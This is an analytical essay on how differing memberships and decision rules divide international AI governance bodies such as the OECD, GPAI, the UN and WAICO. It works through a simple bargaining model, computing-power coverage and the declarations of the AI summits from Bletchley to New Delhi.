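# How differing membership divides international AI governance: the OECD, the United Nations and other bodies

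## The bodies that deal with AI and who may join them

International AI governance is the collection of principles, treaties, technical networks and scientific reviews through which governments try to deal with artificial intelligence together. No single organisation runs it. Several older bodies have taken up AI since 2019, governments have founded others specifically for it, and their memberships differ. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a Paris-based body of mostly rich market economies, includes the United States but not China. The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), founded in Shanghai in July 2026 on China's proposal, includes China but not the United States. The United Nations includes both. A government that wants an agreement on AI therefore has to decide which body to seek it through, and that choice determines which other states will take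 part.

Much of the recent diplomacy concerns advanced AI, often called "frontier AI" in official texts. This means the most capable general-purpose models and the agents (software that carries out long tasks by itself) that developers build on them. Two older agreements cover AI systems of every kind. The OECD adopted its principles in 2019, and UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted its ethics recommendation in 2021, both before general-purpose chatbots reached the public.

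In *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Natorski (2025) distinguishes two ways in which cooperation among states has adapted to AI. Existing organisations such as the OECD and UNESCO added AI to their agendas, and governments set up new frameworks solely for AI, such as the summits that began in Britain in 2023. Companies, academics and campaigners take part in both kinds, often prominently. But Natorski argues that states keep the decisive role in setting the agenda, negotiating texts and carrying them out, which would make a body's member states matter much more than its other participants.

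### The basic terms

International AI governance is fragmented, with many bodies working on the subject and none in charge of the whole. Political scientists use the term regime complex for a set of overlapping bodies on one subject with no hierarchy among them. Kal Raustiala and David Victor introduced the term in 2004 in a study of plant genetic resources. Where an OECD text and a UN text on AI differ, no rule determines which prevails, and no office has the job of reconciling them. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, cite an earlier inventory of the AI regime complex by Johannes Geith, Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg. It lists more than a hundred institutions, concentrated in Europe and only weakly specialised by function.

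A member of a body has a seat in it and a share in its decisions. An adherent is a state that accepts one of the body's texts without being a member. Saudi Arabia, for example, is not an OECD member but has adhered to the OECD's Recommendation on AI, the legal instrument that contains the AI Principles. In *Kingdom Joins OECD Recommendation on AI, First International Standard in Field*, Al Riyadh Daily counted Saudi Arabia among ten non-OECD states that had done so. Adherents have no vote in the OECD Council, which wrote the Recommendation and can revise it.

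An entry rule is the condition a state must meet to join a body or sign its text. Restricted-membership bodies admit only certain states, by invitation, region, wealth or shared values, while universal bodies are open to every state. A decision rule is how a body adopts a text. A text can pass despite some members voting no under majority rule, but not under unanimity. Consensus differs slightly from unanimity because nobody votes. The chair declares a text adopted if no member formally objects, so an unenthusiastic government can let it through by staying silent.

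An intergovernmental assessment is a review of scientific evidence that governments commission and sometimes also approve. The IPCC's reports on climate change are a familiar example. Governments have begun to commission such reviews of AI, and in February 2026 the UN General Assembly appointed a panel of 40 experts to do this work. Where governments must approve the findings, the rules on who may join a body and how it makes decisions apply to the science as well as to the diplomacy.

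### Ten groupings and their rules

The table lists the main bodies. The OECD's AI Principles have their own row because more states accept them than belong to the OECD. Several of the memberships change from year to year, so the table includes dates for the counts where the date matters.

| Body | Members | Entry rule | Decision rule | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | 38 states (February 2026) | Unanimous invitation by existing members | Mutual agreement of all members; an abstention does not block | Decisions bind members; recommendations do not |
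| OECD AI Principles | 38 OECD members and 10 other states | Non-members may adhere to the Recommendation | The OECD Council adopts and revises the text | Not binding |
| Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) | 46 states and the EU (February 2026) | Commitment to the OECD Recommendation on AI | Members take part on an equal footing | Not binding |
| G7 | 7 states; the EU also takes part | No procedure; in practice the members' agreement | Consensus | Not binding |
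| Council of Europe | 46 states | European states, by invitation; its AI convention is also open to some others | Two-thirds vote of ministers to adopt a treaty | Treaties bind states that ratify them |
| Network of AI safety institutes | 9 states and the EU at launch (November 2024) | Invitation | Agreement among members; no formal vote | Not binding |
| AI summit series | No fixed membership; 28 states and the EU backed the first declaration (November 2023) | Invitation by the host | Each government decides whether to sign | Not binding |
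| United Nations | 193 states | Security Council recommendation, then a two-thirds vote of the General Assembly | Majority vote in the Assembly, two-thirds on important questions; often consensus | Assembly resolutions on AI are not binding |
| UNESCO | 194 states | UN members by right; others by a two-thirds vote | Majority for recommendations, two-thirds for conventions | Recommendations do not bind; conventions bind states that ratify |
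| BRICS | 11 states (2025) | Invitation, by agreement of the members | Consensus | Not binding |
| WAICO | 38 signatories (November 2026) | Signature of the founding agreement; China invites further states | Absent from China's summary of the agreement | The founding agreement is a treaty; the organisation is still forming |

Most of what these bodies have adopted on AI is political commitments that no court can enforce. The exception is the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the European Union, which opened a treaty on AI for signature in 2024. Membership gives a government a say over wording that companies and national regulators may later copy, and a place in the expert groups that do the technical work, but seldom a legal right against the other members.

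The Global Partnership on AI is open to countries outside the OECD, but sets a condition for entry. Fourteen countries and the EU established it on 15 June 2020 to support AI consistent with human rights and democratic values, according to the OECD's *Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* (2026). When the partnership merged its work with the OECD's in July 2024, the OECD (2024) announced that it would welcome new members, including developing and emerging economies, if they were committed to the OECD Recommendation on AI. The combined partnership began with 44 countries: the OECD's 38 members plus Argentina, Brazil, India, Serbia, Senegal and Singapore. Malta and Saudi Arabia brought it to 46 in February 2026, by the OECD's count. The eight non-OECD countries have equal standing with OECD members such as the United States and Germany inside the partnership, but not inside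 the OECD itself.

A state can apparently meet the values condition by making a promise about AI policy, whatever its political system. OECD's *GPAI Council Meeting Co-Chairs Summary Statement 2026* (2026) records that ministers at the partnership's 2026 council meeting called expansion "on the basis of shared values" an important objective and, in the same passage, welcomed Saudi Arabia, an absolute monarchy. The condition still excludes governments that will not endorse a text written by others, and the OECD's Recommendation was complete before most of the newcomers joined.

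Only European states can be members of the Council of Europe, but its *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is also open to the EU and to non-European states that helped to draft it, including the United States, Canada and Japan. Any other state needs an invitation, which requires the consent of every state already party to the convention. One state can therefore block an invitation, which makes the convention harder to join than GPAI. The preamble commends cooperation with further states "that share the same values". The convention is the only text in the table that binds anyone on the substance of AI policy.

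Universal bodies also have entry rules, but these rarely exclude any state. Under UNESCO's constitution, UN members have a right to join, and a state outside the UN can be admitted on the recommendation of the Executive Board and a two-thirds vote of the General Conference. States are also free to leave, and in July 2025 the United States gave notice that it would quit UNESCO with effect from 31 December 2026. From then on, the UN will still include both the United States and China, but UNESCO, the UN agency with the longest-standing agreement on AI, will not.

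Three of the groupings have hardly any rules of admission. The G7 has no charter, and neither does BRICS, which Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa formed and have since enlarged. The host government decides whom to invite to each AI summit, so the participants changed between Bletchley Park in 2023, Seoul in 2024, Paris in 2025 and New Delhi in 2026. The United States and Britain attended the Paris summit but declined to sign its declaration. The network of AI safety institutes is also informal, but its members are technical agencies, the government offices that test advanced models. In December 2025 they dropped "safety" from the network's name and renamed it after measurement and evaluation.

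Representatives of 29 countries signed WAICO's founding agreement on 16 July 2026, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Eight more signed at the end of that month, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026): Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica. By 9 November the Chinese foreign ministry was citing 38 founding members, according to a report for the state news agency Xinhua by 曹 and 孙 (2026), *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*. That figure counts signatures, but a state normally has to ratify or accept a treaty after signing before it is bound, and far fewer governments are on record as having done so. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to Beijing Daily's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026), and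 China's foreign ministry described China as the first to do so. Russia's government then accepted the agreement by decree, as Vesti.ru's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* (2026) reported on 18 November.

It is less certain whether the agreement is in force yet. *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026), from the Russian business outlet Klerk.ru, gives 26 November 2026 as the date of entry into force, but it gives the same date for the Russian decree, so the article may conflate the two. When China ratified the agreement, its foreign ministry still described the organisation as in preparation.

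### Do entry rules go with priorities?

Guey and colleagues tried to measure numerically whether membership rules affect a body's priorities. They chose fifteen instruments and institutions, each of which is international in scope, has at least one explicit commitment on AI governance, and is among the most prominent of its kind. They wanted the sample to cover four blocs: Western and like-minded bodies, universal bodies, regional strategies from the Global South (the developing countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America), and the China-led cluster.

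Each case was coded by its rule for admitting members, based on a public founding document. The method uses four categories. Values-gated bodies admit states that share certain commitments, capability-gated bodies admit states with a certain level of development or capacity, regional bodies admit states from one part of the world, and universal-open bodies admit any sovereign state. The published table adds a fifth label, "club", for three cases that fit none of the four.

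They then scored how much emphasis each text puts on seven families of principle, at 0, 0.5 or 1 for each family. Five of the seven go into a single index:

$$\text{orientation} = (\text{sovereignty} + \text{development} + \text{openness}) - (\text{rights} + \text{safety})$$

A negative score marks a text that leans towards rights and safety, and a positive score one that leans towards sovereignty and development. The index can run from −2 to +3 because it has two terms on the negative side and three on the positive. The EU's AI Act, the one domestic-style statute in the sample, scores −2.0, which is possible only with full marks for rights and safety and nothing for the other three terms. A score of zero can mean either that a text has little of anything or that it has a lot of both.

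| Entry code | Cases and their orientation scores |
|---|---|
| Values-gated | Council of Europe convention −1.5; G7 code of conduct for AI developers −1.5; GPAI −1.0; network of AI safety institutes −1.0 |
| Capability-gated | OECD AI Principles −1.0 |
| Regional | EU AI Act −2.0; guide of the Southeast Asian bloc ASEAN 0.0; African Union strategy +1.5 |
| Club | Bletchley summit −1.0; Seoul summit −0.5; BRICS statement +2.0 |
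| Universal-open | UN dialogue and scientific panel 0.0; UNESCO recommendation +1.0; China's 2023 AI governance initiative +1.5; WAICO +2.0 |

The main result is in the first and last rows. All four bodies that screen for shared values lean towards rights and safety, and none of the four that are open to everyone does. Guey and colleagues argue that WAICO was designed to fill a gap, since no established organisation was both open to any state and focused on development first. They found a similar divide on a separate scale for development, where none of the eight Western and like-minded cases scored high on closing the gap in AI capacity between countries, while six of the other seven did.

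However, the OECD Principles, the EU's law and both summit declarations also lean towards rights and safety, though none of them has a values gate. China signed the Bletchley declaration, which scores the same as GPAI. Texts can evidently concentrate on rights and safety without a values gate if the host picks the topic and the invited states are willing to discuss it. The regional row fits least well with the theory that entry rules shape priorities, because its three bodies have the same kind of gate but their scores cover nearly the whole range. The particular region seems to matter more than the fact that the gate is regional.

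The comparison is also somewhat circular. Guey and colleagues judge whether a body is values-gated largely from its founding language about human rights and democracy, and judge its orientation from its founding statement of purpose. A text that invokes human rights throughout will tend to be coded as values-gated and also score high for rights, so part of the correlation may come from coding the same sentences twice.

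The sample is also limited. Fifteen hand-picked cases out of more than a hundred cannot support much statistical analysis, and Guey and colleagues describe their selection only as a legible cross-section. China's 2023 initiative and the organisation meant to carry it out make up two of the four universal-open cases. Without them, only the UN at zero and UNESCO at +1.0 remain, a modest lean based on two bodies in one system. No second team has independently scored the documents to check the coding, and Guey and colleagues name this as the natural next step. They did publish the scores and the dataset, so others can dispute individual codes.

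The paper is a June 2026 draft. Four of its five authors work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and the fifth is in Rio de Janeiro. Those affiliations are a reason to want a replication from elsewhere, especially of the claim that WAICO fills a real gap, though they do not make the codes wrong. The timing matters more, because the draft appeared a month before the founding agreement. The WAICO score therefore rests on speeches and an action plan, while the comparison cases include negotiated legal texts. Early statements of purpose are usually broader and more generous than treaties, which have to be specific about money and votes.

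Guey and colleagues set out three expectations that could be tested against the finished organisation: its members would be mainly developing countries absent from the Western-led bodies, membership would carry no political or values condition, and there would be little overlap with GPAI. The signatures allow a first check. RIA Novosti's *Россия и КНР создали организацию по сотрудничеству в области ИИ* (2026) named all 29 original signatories, and AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) counted 10 African and 12 Asian countries among them. The eight from the end of July bring the known total to 37. None is a member of the OECD. Three (Brazil, Senegal and Serbia) belong to GPAI, compared with about nine expected in a random draw of 37 UN members, so the overlap is small, as predicted.

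The evidence on the second expectation is thinner. China's foreign ministry summarised the agreement as creating an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. The summary mentioned no political condition on joining, but it comes from the host government and is weak evidence of the agreement's terms for accession.

A few states do not fit the two-pole picture well. Kenya was a founding member of the network of AI safety institutes, which Guey and colleagues classify as values-gated, and is also an original signatory of WAICO. Georgia signed the Council of Europe's AI convention on the day it opened in September 2024 and signed the WAICO agreement less than two years later. Serbia belongs to the Council of Europe, GPAI and WAICO. Governments like these can easily combine the two kinds of membership because almost nothing in the table binds its members.

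### Who is left out

The best-known measure of exclusion comes from *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of the High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of experts appointed by the UN Secretary-General. The body counted which states took part in each of seven prominent initiatives from outside the United Nations. Seven states were party to all of them, while 118, mostly in the Global South, were party to none.

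The seven initiatives were the OECD AI Principles, the AI principles that the G20 group of large economies adopted in 2019, the drafting of the Council of Europe's convention, a GPAI ministerial declaration, a statement by G7 ministers, and the declarations of the Bletchley and Seoul summits. Only the G7's members were party to all seven, partly because no other country could be party to the G7 statement. That restriction does not affect the figure of 118, well over half of the UN's members, because it counts only states that were party to none of the seven. China took part in two, the G20 principles and Bletchley.

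The count is now out of date, and even in 2024 it covered only part of AI diplomacy because it deliberately left out UN bodies. The same 118 states could vote on AI resolutions in the General Assembly, and nearly all of them belonged to UNESCO when it adopted its recommendation on AI ethics in 2021. But they had no part in the smaller bodies, where governments had written the more detailed texts. Natorski, who draws on the same report, calls it a paradox that frameworks multiply while only a few states take part actively and continuously in the most significant ones.

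Since then, the restricted-membership bodies have done little to reduce the number. The two countries that joined GPAI in 2026 were not among the 118, because Malta already belonged to the Council of Europe and Saudi Arabia to the G20. WAICO has reduced the number far more. A comparison of the membership lists shows that 28 of its 37 known signatories had no part in any of the seven initiatives. They include Pakistan, Vietnam, Ethiopia, Tanzania and Algeria, populous countries that until this year belonged to no intergovernmental body devoted to AI. The United Nations has also opened a standing forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which every member state may attend. It first met in Geneva in July 2026.

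About 90 other states had no part in the seven initiatives and are not known to have signed the WAICO agreement, though a few of them signed the Paris summit's declaration in 2025. Small states make up much of this group. Being allowed to join solves only part of the problem for a government with a handful of diplomats in Geneva or New York, because it also needs someone to read the drafts and attend each session.

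According to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Shanghai conference at which WAICO was announced that "every nation needs a seat at the table". WAICO gives the 28 newcomers a seat in a body that does not include the United States, any other G7 government or, so far as the signatures are known, any OECD member. The United Nations is their only standing forum on AI that includes both the United States and China.

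## How membership and voting rules shape what states can agree

A body that includes both the United States and China can adopt only what both will accept, unless its rules let the other members outvote one of them. A smaller body can leave out a reluctant government and write a stricter text, but that text does not cover the government's companies and data centres. A simple model with seven states shows how these effects arise, and when a weak text for everyone is worth more than a strict one for a few.

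### The ceiling model

Suppose that diplomats could score every possible text on AI by strictness, from 0 (governments promise nothing) to 10 (international inspectors test every advanced model before release). Each government has a ceiling. It accepts any text up to that score and rejects anything stricter. Suppose also that seven states have ceilings of 2, 3, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, and that negotiators adopt the strictest text that can pass. These ceilings are invented, since nobody has measured the real ones.

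Under consensus, any state can block a text. The first state accepts nothing above 2, so the seven states agree on a text at 2. A two-thirds majority needs five of the seven votes. Five states accept a text at 5 but only four accept one at 6, so the result is 5. A club that leaves out the two most reluctant states can also reach 5 by consensus.

| Members | Decision rule | States that must accept | Strictest text that passes |
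|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | Consensus | 7 | 2 |
| All seven | Two-thirds majority | 5 | 5 |
| All seven | Simple majority | 4 | 6 |
| The five with the highest ceilings | Consensus | 5 | 5 |

Under consensus, the views of the other six states have no effect on the result. If the keenest government raised its ceiling from 9 to 10, the text would stay at 2. Entry rules determine which states take part in the negotiations, but they make a text stricter only if they keep out the reluctant ones. A club that excluded the states at 8 and 9 would still get a text at 2.

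Small groups of states sometimes form around undemanding texts. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint statement, signed in Washington in June 2026, that aligned the United States and 34 other countries on a "pro-growth approach to AI". The signatories were a small minority of the world's states, but their aim was not to regulate more strictly than the rest.

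Majority voting usually achieves less than the table suggests, because a majority vote does not normally bind the states that vote against. The two outvoted states in the example could therefore ignore the text at 5. The main exception is the European Union, where a qualified majority of governments can pass laws that the others must obey. No worldwide body has that power over AI.

A text adopted by vote in a universal body still differs from one agreed in a club. The outvoted states took part in the drafting and may have changed the wording, and they can accept the text later without applying for admission. But the number of states that follow each text may be the same.

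### Strictness multiplied by coverage

A strict text that covers very little AI development may achieve less than a weak text that covers nearly all of it. Multiplying strictness by coverage gives a crude comparison. Computing power is a reasonable measure of coverage because training and running advanced models takes very large numbers of specialised chips, and governments can regulate the data centres on their territory.

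$$\text{score} = \text{strictness} \times \text{share of computing power covered}$$

The universal text scores 2 × 100% = 2. The five-state club's score depends on how much computing power the two excluded states hold. If they hold 15% between them, the club scores 5 × 85% = 4.25, more than twice the universal text's score. If they hold 75%, the club scores 5 × 25% = 1.25, and the weak universal text scores higher.

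The two options are equal when the excluded states hold 60%. More generally, if the club's text has strictness $s_c$ and the universal text has strictness $s_u$, the club does better as long as the excluded share $x$ satisfies

$$x < 1 - \frac{s_u}{s_c}$$

A majority vote that does not bind its opponents gets the same score as the club, since the same five states carry out the same text. A majority vote that did bind them would score 5 × 100% = 5, the best result at that level of strictness. Reluctant governments rarely agree to such a rule in advance, because it would bind them to terms they oppose.

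### Where the computing power is

In 2025 the United States had an estimated 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI computing clusters, China had 15%, and the rest of the world had 10%. These figures come from the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), the first report from the UN's 40-member expert panel.

In the example, excluding China and one minor state is worthwhile for a club if it raises the text's strength from 2 to 5, but excluding the United States for the same gain is not. Excluding both China and the United States would leave the club with 10% of the computing power and a score of 0.5. Even a text with a strength of 9, the highest ceiling in the example, would score only 0.9 without them, less than half the score of the weak universal text.

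These estimates rest on incomplete data. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) reported the same two percentages as of March 2025 in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. They compiled a dataset of about 500 systems from company announcements and other public sources, and estimated that it covered only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, though they thought the distribution was broadly representative. They also noted that a machine's location does not determine who uses it, because customers abroad can rent computing power through the cloud.

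A more recent estimate uses customs records to track where chips go. According to *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of data and reports from the research group Epoch AI, 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. With these shares, the club would score 4.5 without China and 1.4 without the United States, so the conclusion is the same. The Chinese figure is less certain than the American one because it's hard to count smuggled chips, which Epoch AI estimated in April 2026 made up roughly a third of China's computing power, with a wide range of uncertainty.

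The choice of measure matters more than the choice of dataset. The UN panel's report also counts "notable" AI models by the country of the institution that produced them. For 2025 it lists 59 from the United States (55%), 35 from China (33%) and 13 from everywhere else. Using these shares lowers the club's score without China to about 3.4 and raises its score without the United States to about 2.2, slightly better than the universal text. Computing power is probably the better guide for advanced AI, because a count of models gives a cheap model the same weight as an expensive one. But the case against leaving out the United States is overwhelming only if computing power is the right measure.

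Multiplying the two quantities is questionable because it assumes that an agreement covering 85% of computing power does 85% as much good as one that covers all of it. This overstates the agreement's value if a single developer outside it could cause a catastrophe, and understates the value of an agreement on methods of testing models, which ten governments can use even if nobody else adopts them.

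The model also assumes that a government's ceiling does not depend on who else takes part, which competition makes doubtful. A government may be willing to slow down its own companies if its main rival does the same, but unwilling if the rival stays outside. Leaving out a reluctant power could therefore lower the ceilings of the states that remain. In the example with 15% excluded, the club's text would have to drop from 5 to below about 2.4 before the universal text did better. A fierce enough rivalry could cause a drop that large.

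### Numbers and outliers

Large bodies are often said to be unable to agree because they have so many members. A simple calculation seems to support this. Suppose that each member of a consensus body has a 1% chance of blocking a given text, and that each decides independently. The chance that nobody blocks it among $n$ members is

$$P = 0.99^n$$

This gives 93% for 7 states (the size of the G7), 68% for 38 states (the OECD) and 14% for 193 states (the United Nations).

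In practice, however, states' objections are correlated, because governments negotiate in regional and political groups, follow the lead of allies, and often have no strong view on a technical text. If all 193 states took the same position, the chance of agreement would be 99%, the same as for a single state. The actual chance depends mostly on the number of distinct positions, which rises much more slowly than the membership.

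One likely objector can reduce the chance of agreement more than many unlikely ones. If one of the seven states in the small group had a 50% chance of blocking, the group's chance of agreement would fall from 93% to 47%, well below the 68% for a body of 38 states without such a member. The G7 and the OECD both include the United States, so having fewer members does not protect either from an American objection.

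Even when states have the same formal right to block a text, a powerful state's objection is much harder to ignore. A small state that objects alone comes under pressure to stay silent, and the others lose little coverage if they proceed without it. If the United States objects, the others must choose between a weaker text and one that leaves out most of the world's AI computing power.

### Research on breadth and depth

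Political scientists call the number of states in an agreement its breadth and the extent of their commitments its depth. The ceiling model implies that broader agreements are shallower. Researchers have studied this trade-off for decades, mostly in trade and environmental agreements, and several doubt that it is that general.

Barbara Koremenos, Charles Lipson and Duncan Snidal (2001), in *The Rational Design of International Institutions*, argued that governments choose membership rules to suit the problem they face. They offered three conjectures about membership:

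- Membership will be more restricted where states are tempted to cheat, because a club can deny its benefits to states that do not contribute.
- It will also be more restricted where governments are unsure of each other's intentions, because meeting a costly entry condition shows that a state is serious.
- It will be more inclusive where the main dispute is over who gets what, because a larger group can trade concessions across more interests.

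On this reasoning, governments would use a small group to share sensitive results from testing advanced models, and a large one to discuss access to AI and help for poorer countries. The conjectures also make it hard to show that small clubs cause strict texts. If governments take their demanding projects to small clubs, those clubs will have stricter texts even if their entry rules have no effect on strictness.

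Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal also expected each member to have less control over decisions as the membership grows. The bodies that deal with AI roughly fit this pattern. The G7, BRICS and the OECD all require general agreement, while the larger Council of Europe, UNESCO and United Nations can vote, though the General Assembly often chooses not to.

In *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998), George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom used a formal model to compare a body that admits all states at the start with one that begins with the most cooperative states and admits others as their preferences move closer to the members'. They found that the gradual approach can produce deeper cooperation, even after the body has grown.

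In the seven-state example, if the states at 7, 8 and 9 start alone, they can agree on a text at 7 by consensus. The state at 6 will not accept that text yet, but it may join later if its politics change or if membership brings benefits it wants. Once it has joined, it cannot weaken the text without the founders' consent. The same consensus rule that keeps a new text weak therefore protects a strict text that already exists. The European Union has grown in much this way, with each new member accepting the body of law already in place.

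The strategy needs something that makes outsiders want to join, as the EU's market did. A club on AI might offer access to chips or advanced models, but a government that can build its own has less reason to accept the club's terms. The approach therefore seems most promising for states with little computing power and least promising for China or the United States, whose participation would add the most coverage.

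Michael Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, argued that the trade-off between broad membership and deep commitments disappears when members can make different levels of commitment. The trade-off arises when every member must adopt the same policy, because the text then has to suit the most reluctant state. If commitments can differ, that state can join with a modest one without changing anyone else's. Trade agreements work this way when each country negotiates its own tariff schedule.

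In the example, separate commitments would let each of the seven states promise as much as its ceiling allowed, raising the average from 2 to 5.7. The advantage remains when the reluctant states are powerful. If the two states with the lowest ceilings held 75% of the computing power and the other five shared the rest equally, separate commitments would score at least 3.25, compared with 2 for the uniform universal text and 1.25 for the club.

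That result depends on governments keeping their commitments high while a rival's are low, so the earlier doubt about competition applies fully here. Separate commitments also make it easier to promise very little. A state at 2 contributes no more than it would have under the uniform text, and the other states can complain but cannot make it do more.

Thomas Bernauer and three co-authors (2013), in *Is There a "Depth versus Participation" Dilemma in International Cooperation?*, tested the trade-off on more than 200 global environmental treaties. They divided depth into several treaty features and examined how each affected the number of countries that joined. Precise obligations reduced participation. Monitoring and enforcement provisions did not have the expected deterrent effect. Assistance to members increased participation substantially, and dispute settlement procedures also tended to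 increase it.

Many governments say they want assistance, which is encouraging for anyone who wants an AI agreement that is both broad and demanding. Before the UN's Global Dialogue met in July 2026, the organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues note that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. An agreement that combined testing requirements with training and computing resources might attract states that would refuse the requirements alone.

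The evidence applies only partly to AI. Counting the countries that join a treaty gives a small island state the same weight as a superpower, and help with training or equipment would do little to persuade the United States or China. Environmental treaties also deal with goods that most states want to some degree, whereas the leading AI powers see part of their AI work as a military and commercial contest.

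### The summit declarations

The AI summits allow a rough test of the model, because several hosts have asked overlapping groups of governments to back texts on the same subject. Each government decides for itself whether to sign, so a refusal reduces the number of signatories but does not block the text.

A host therefore has to choose between strictness and signatures. In the seven-state example, a text at 2 would get seven signatures, a text at 5 would get five, and a text at 8 would get two. A host that wanted the highest product of strictness and signatures would choose 5, while one that mainly wanted many signatures would choose 2.

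| Text | Backed by | US | China | Computing power covered | Main content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 states and the EU | Yes | Yes | At least 90% | Shared concern about advanced AI; joint research |
| Bletchley testing statement, November 2023 | 10 states and the EU | Yes | No | 75–85% | External tests of advanced models before and after release |
| Seoul Declaration, May 2024 | 10 states and the EU | Yes | No | 75–85% | Cooperation among AI safety institutes |
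| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | 27 states and the EU | Yes | No | 75–85% | Joint work on thresholds for severe risk |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | About 60 states, the EU and the African Union Commission | No | Yes | 15–25% | Wider access, openness and sustainability |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | 86 states and two international organisations | Yes | Yes | At least 90% | Voluntary initiatives |

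The coverage column uses the UN panel's 2025 shares for all six texts, so it is only a rough guide for the earlier ones. The ranges reflect uncertainty about how much of the remaining 10% belongs to the signatories.

The best comparison comes from Bletchley, where two texts shared a host, a date and most of their governments. The broad one, the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, a striking statement for the United States and China to make together. Its commitments were much milder. The signatories resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop their own policies, which might differ "based on national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". That phrase lets each state set its own level, in line with Gilligan's argument,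 but does not require any state to specify what the level is.

On the second day, leaders of ten of those countries and the EU met ten AI companies. China did not take part. According to the chair's statement, published by the UK government as *Safety Testing* (2023), the participating governments recognised a growing role for themselves in seeing that advanced models developed in their countries are externally evaluated before and after deployment. They also planned to share the outcomes with other countries where the models would be used, if this could be done safely. The statement was not binding, but it was more specific than the declaration about what governments should do.

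This outcome matches the model's prediction, and excluding China reduced coverage relatively little. But that does not prove that China's absence explains the outcome. The host chose the smaller group to discuss national security with companies from their own countries, and may never have offered the testing text to the other 18 governments, some of which might have accepted it.

The Seoul summit fits this pattern less well. The leaders of the same ten countries and the EU adopted a declaration, and ministers from 27 countries and the EU adopted a separate statement the next day. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces both. The leaders' text refers to "democratic values", a phrase absent from the ministers' text and from the Bletchley Declaration. However, the larger group was more specific about the risks of advanced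 AI. Ministers said that severe risks could come from models that help people make chemical or biological weapons, or that evade human oversight. They planned to identify the thresholds at which such risks would be severe, and aimed to have proposals ready before the Paris summit.

So a text with many more signatories can also be more demanding on a particular point. The 17 additional countries included India, Indonesia, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia, and none of them prevented the statement on thresholds. They had agreed only to further work, which committed them to little, and the Paris statement that followed contained no thresholds. But the comparison supports the earlier point that the identity of the members matters more than their number.

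*The AI Seoul Summit*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, says the hosts invited China only to the ministerial meeting. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji's participation* (2024) lists China among the participants in that meeting, and MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) confirms that China attended but was not part of the agreement. China was therefore absent from the leaders' declaration because it was not invited to the leaders' session, while its absence from the ministers' statement looks more like a choice.

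A state can be missing from a list of signatories without having refused to sign, though. Brazil and Ireland also backed the Bletchley Declaration and are not on the Seoul ministers' list, but Ireland belongs to the EU, whose representative joined the statement.

The Paris summit is the hardest case to explain with the model. The French hosts shifted the focus from the dangers of advanced AI models to access, openness and AI's environmental impact. About 60 countries signed the summit statement, including China and India, but the United States and Britain did not. It had roughly twice as many signatories as the Bletchley Declaration, but they accounted for at most a quarter of the world's AI computing power, a far smaller share than the ten countries behind the testing statement.

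A single scale of strictness cannot easily explain these refusals. The Paris statement contained little that governments would have had to enforce. The United States warned that regulation could hold back innovation, which is at least an objection to strictness, but Britain complained that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security. A government can evidently reject a text because it is too weak or focuses on the wrong subject. A better model would need several scales, each with a minimum and a maximum acceptable level.

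The American refusal also shows that the most a state will accept can change with its government. The United States backed all the Bletchley and Seoul texts under President Biden, then refused the Paris statement three weeks after President Trump took office. An agreement negotiated around one administration's limits may be unacceptable to the next, which is a particular problem for texts that no legislature has ratified.

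The United States signed again in New Delhi, together with China. Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026) reported that 86 countries backed the declaration and that India had delayed its release by a day to gain more signatures. The day before, Michael Kratsios, the head of the American delegation, had told the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI". He could sign the declaration without contradicting himself because it contained no concrete commitment to regulate. According to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026), it highlighted voluntary initiatives such as pooling research capabilities, and its language on risk was that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important".

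Between the Bletchley and New Delhi summits, the number of states signing the declaration tripled and the language about AI's dangers became much weaker. The model predicts this pattern, but growth in membership is only one possible cause. The American government had changed, and each host had its own priorities. The number of signatures had also become a measure of a summit's success, which gives hosts a reason to prefer an undemanding text.

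Critics disagreed about the value of the long list of signatories. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told the news agency AFP that broad support, especially from the United States, showed that the industry approved of the agenda. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who campaigns for AI safety, called the commitments "not completely inconsequential" and wanted countries to build on them with binding commitments.

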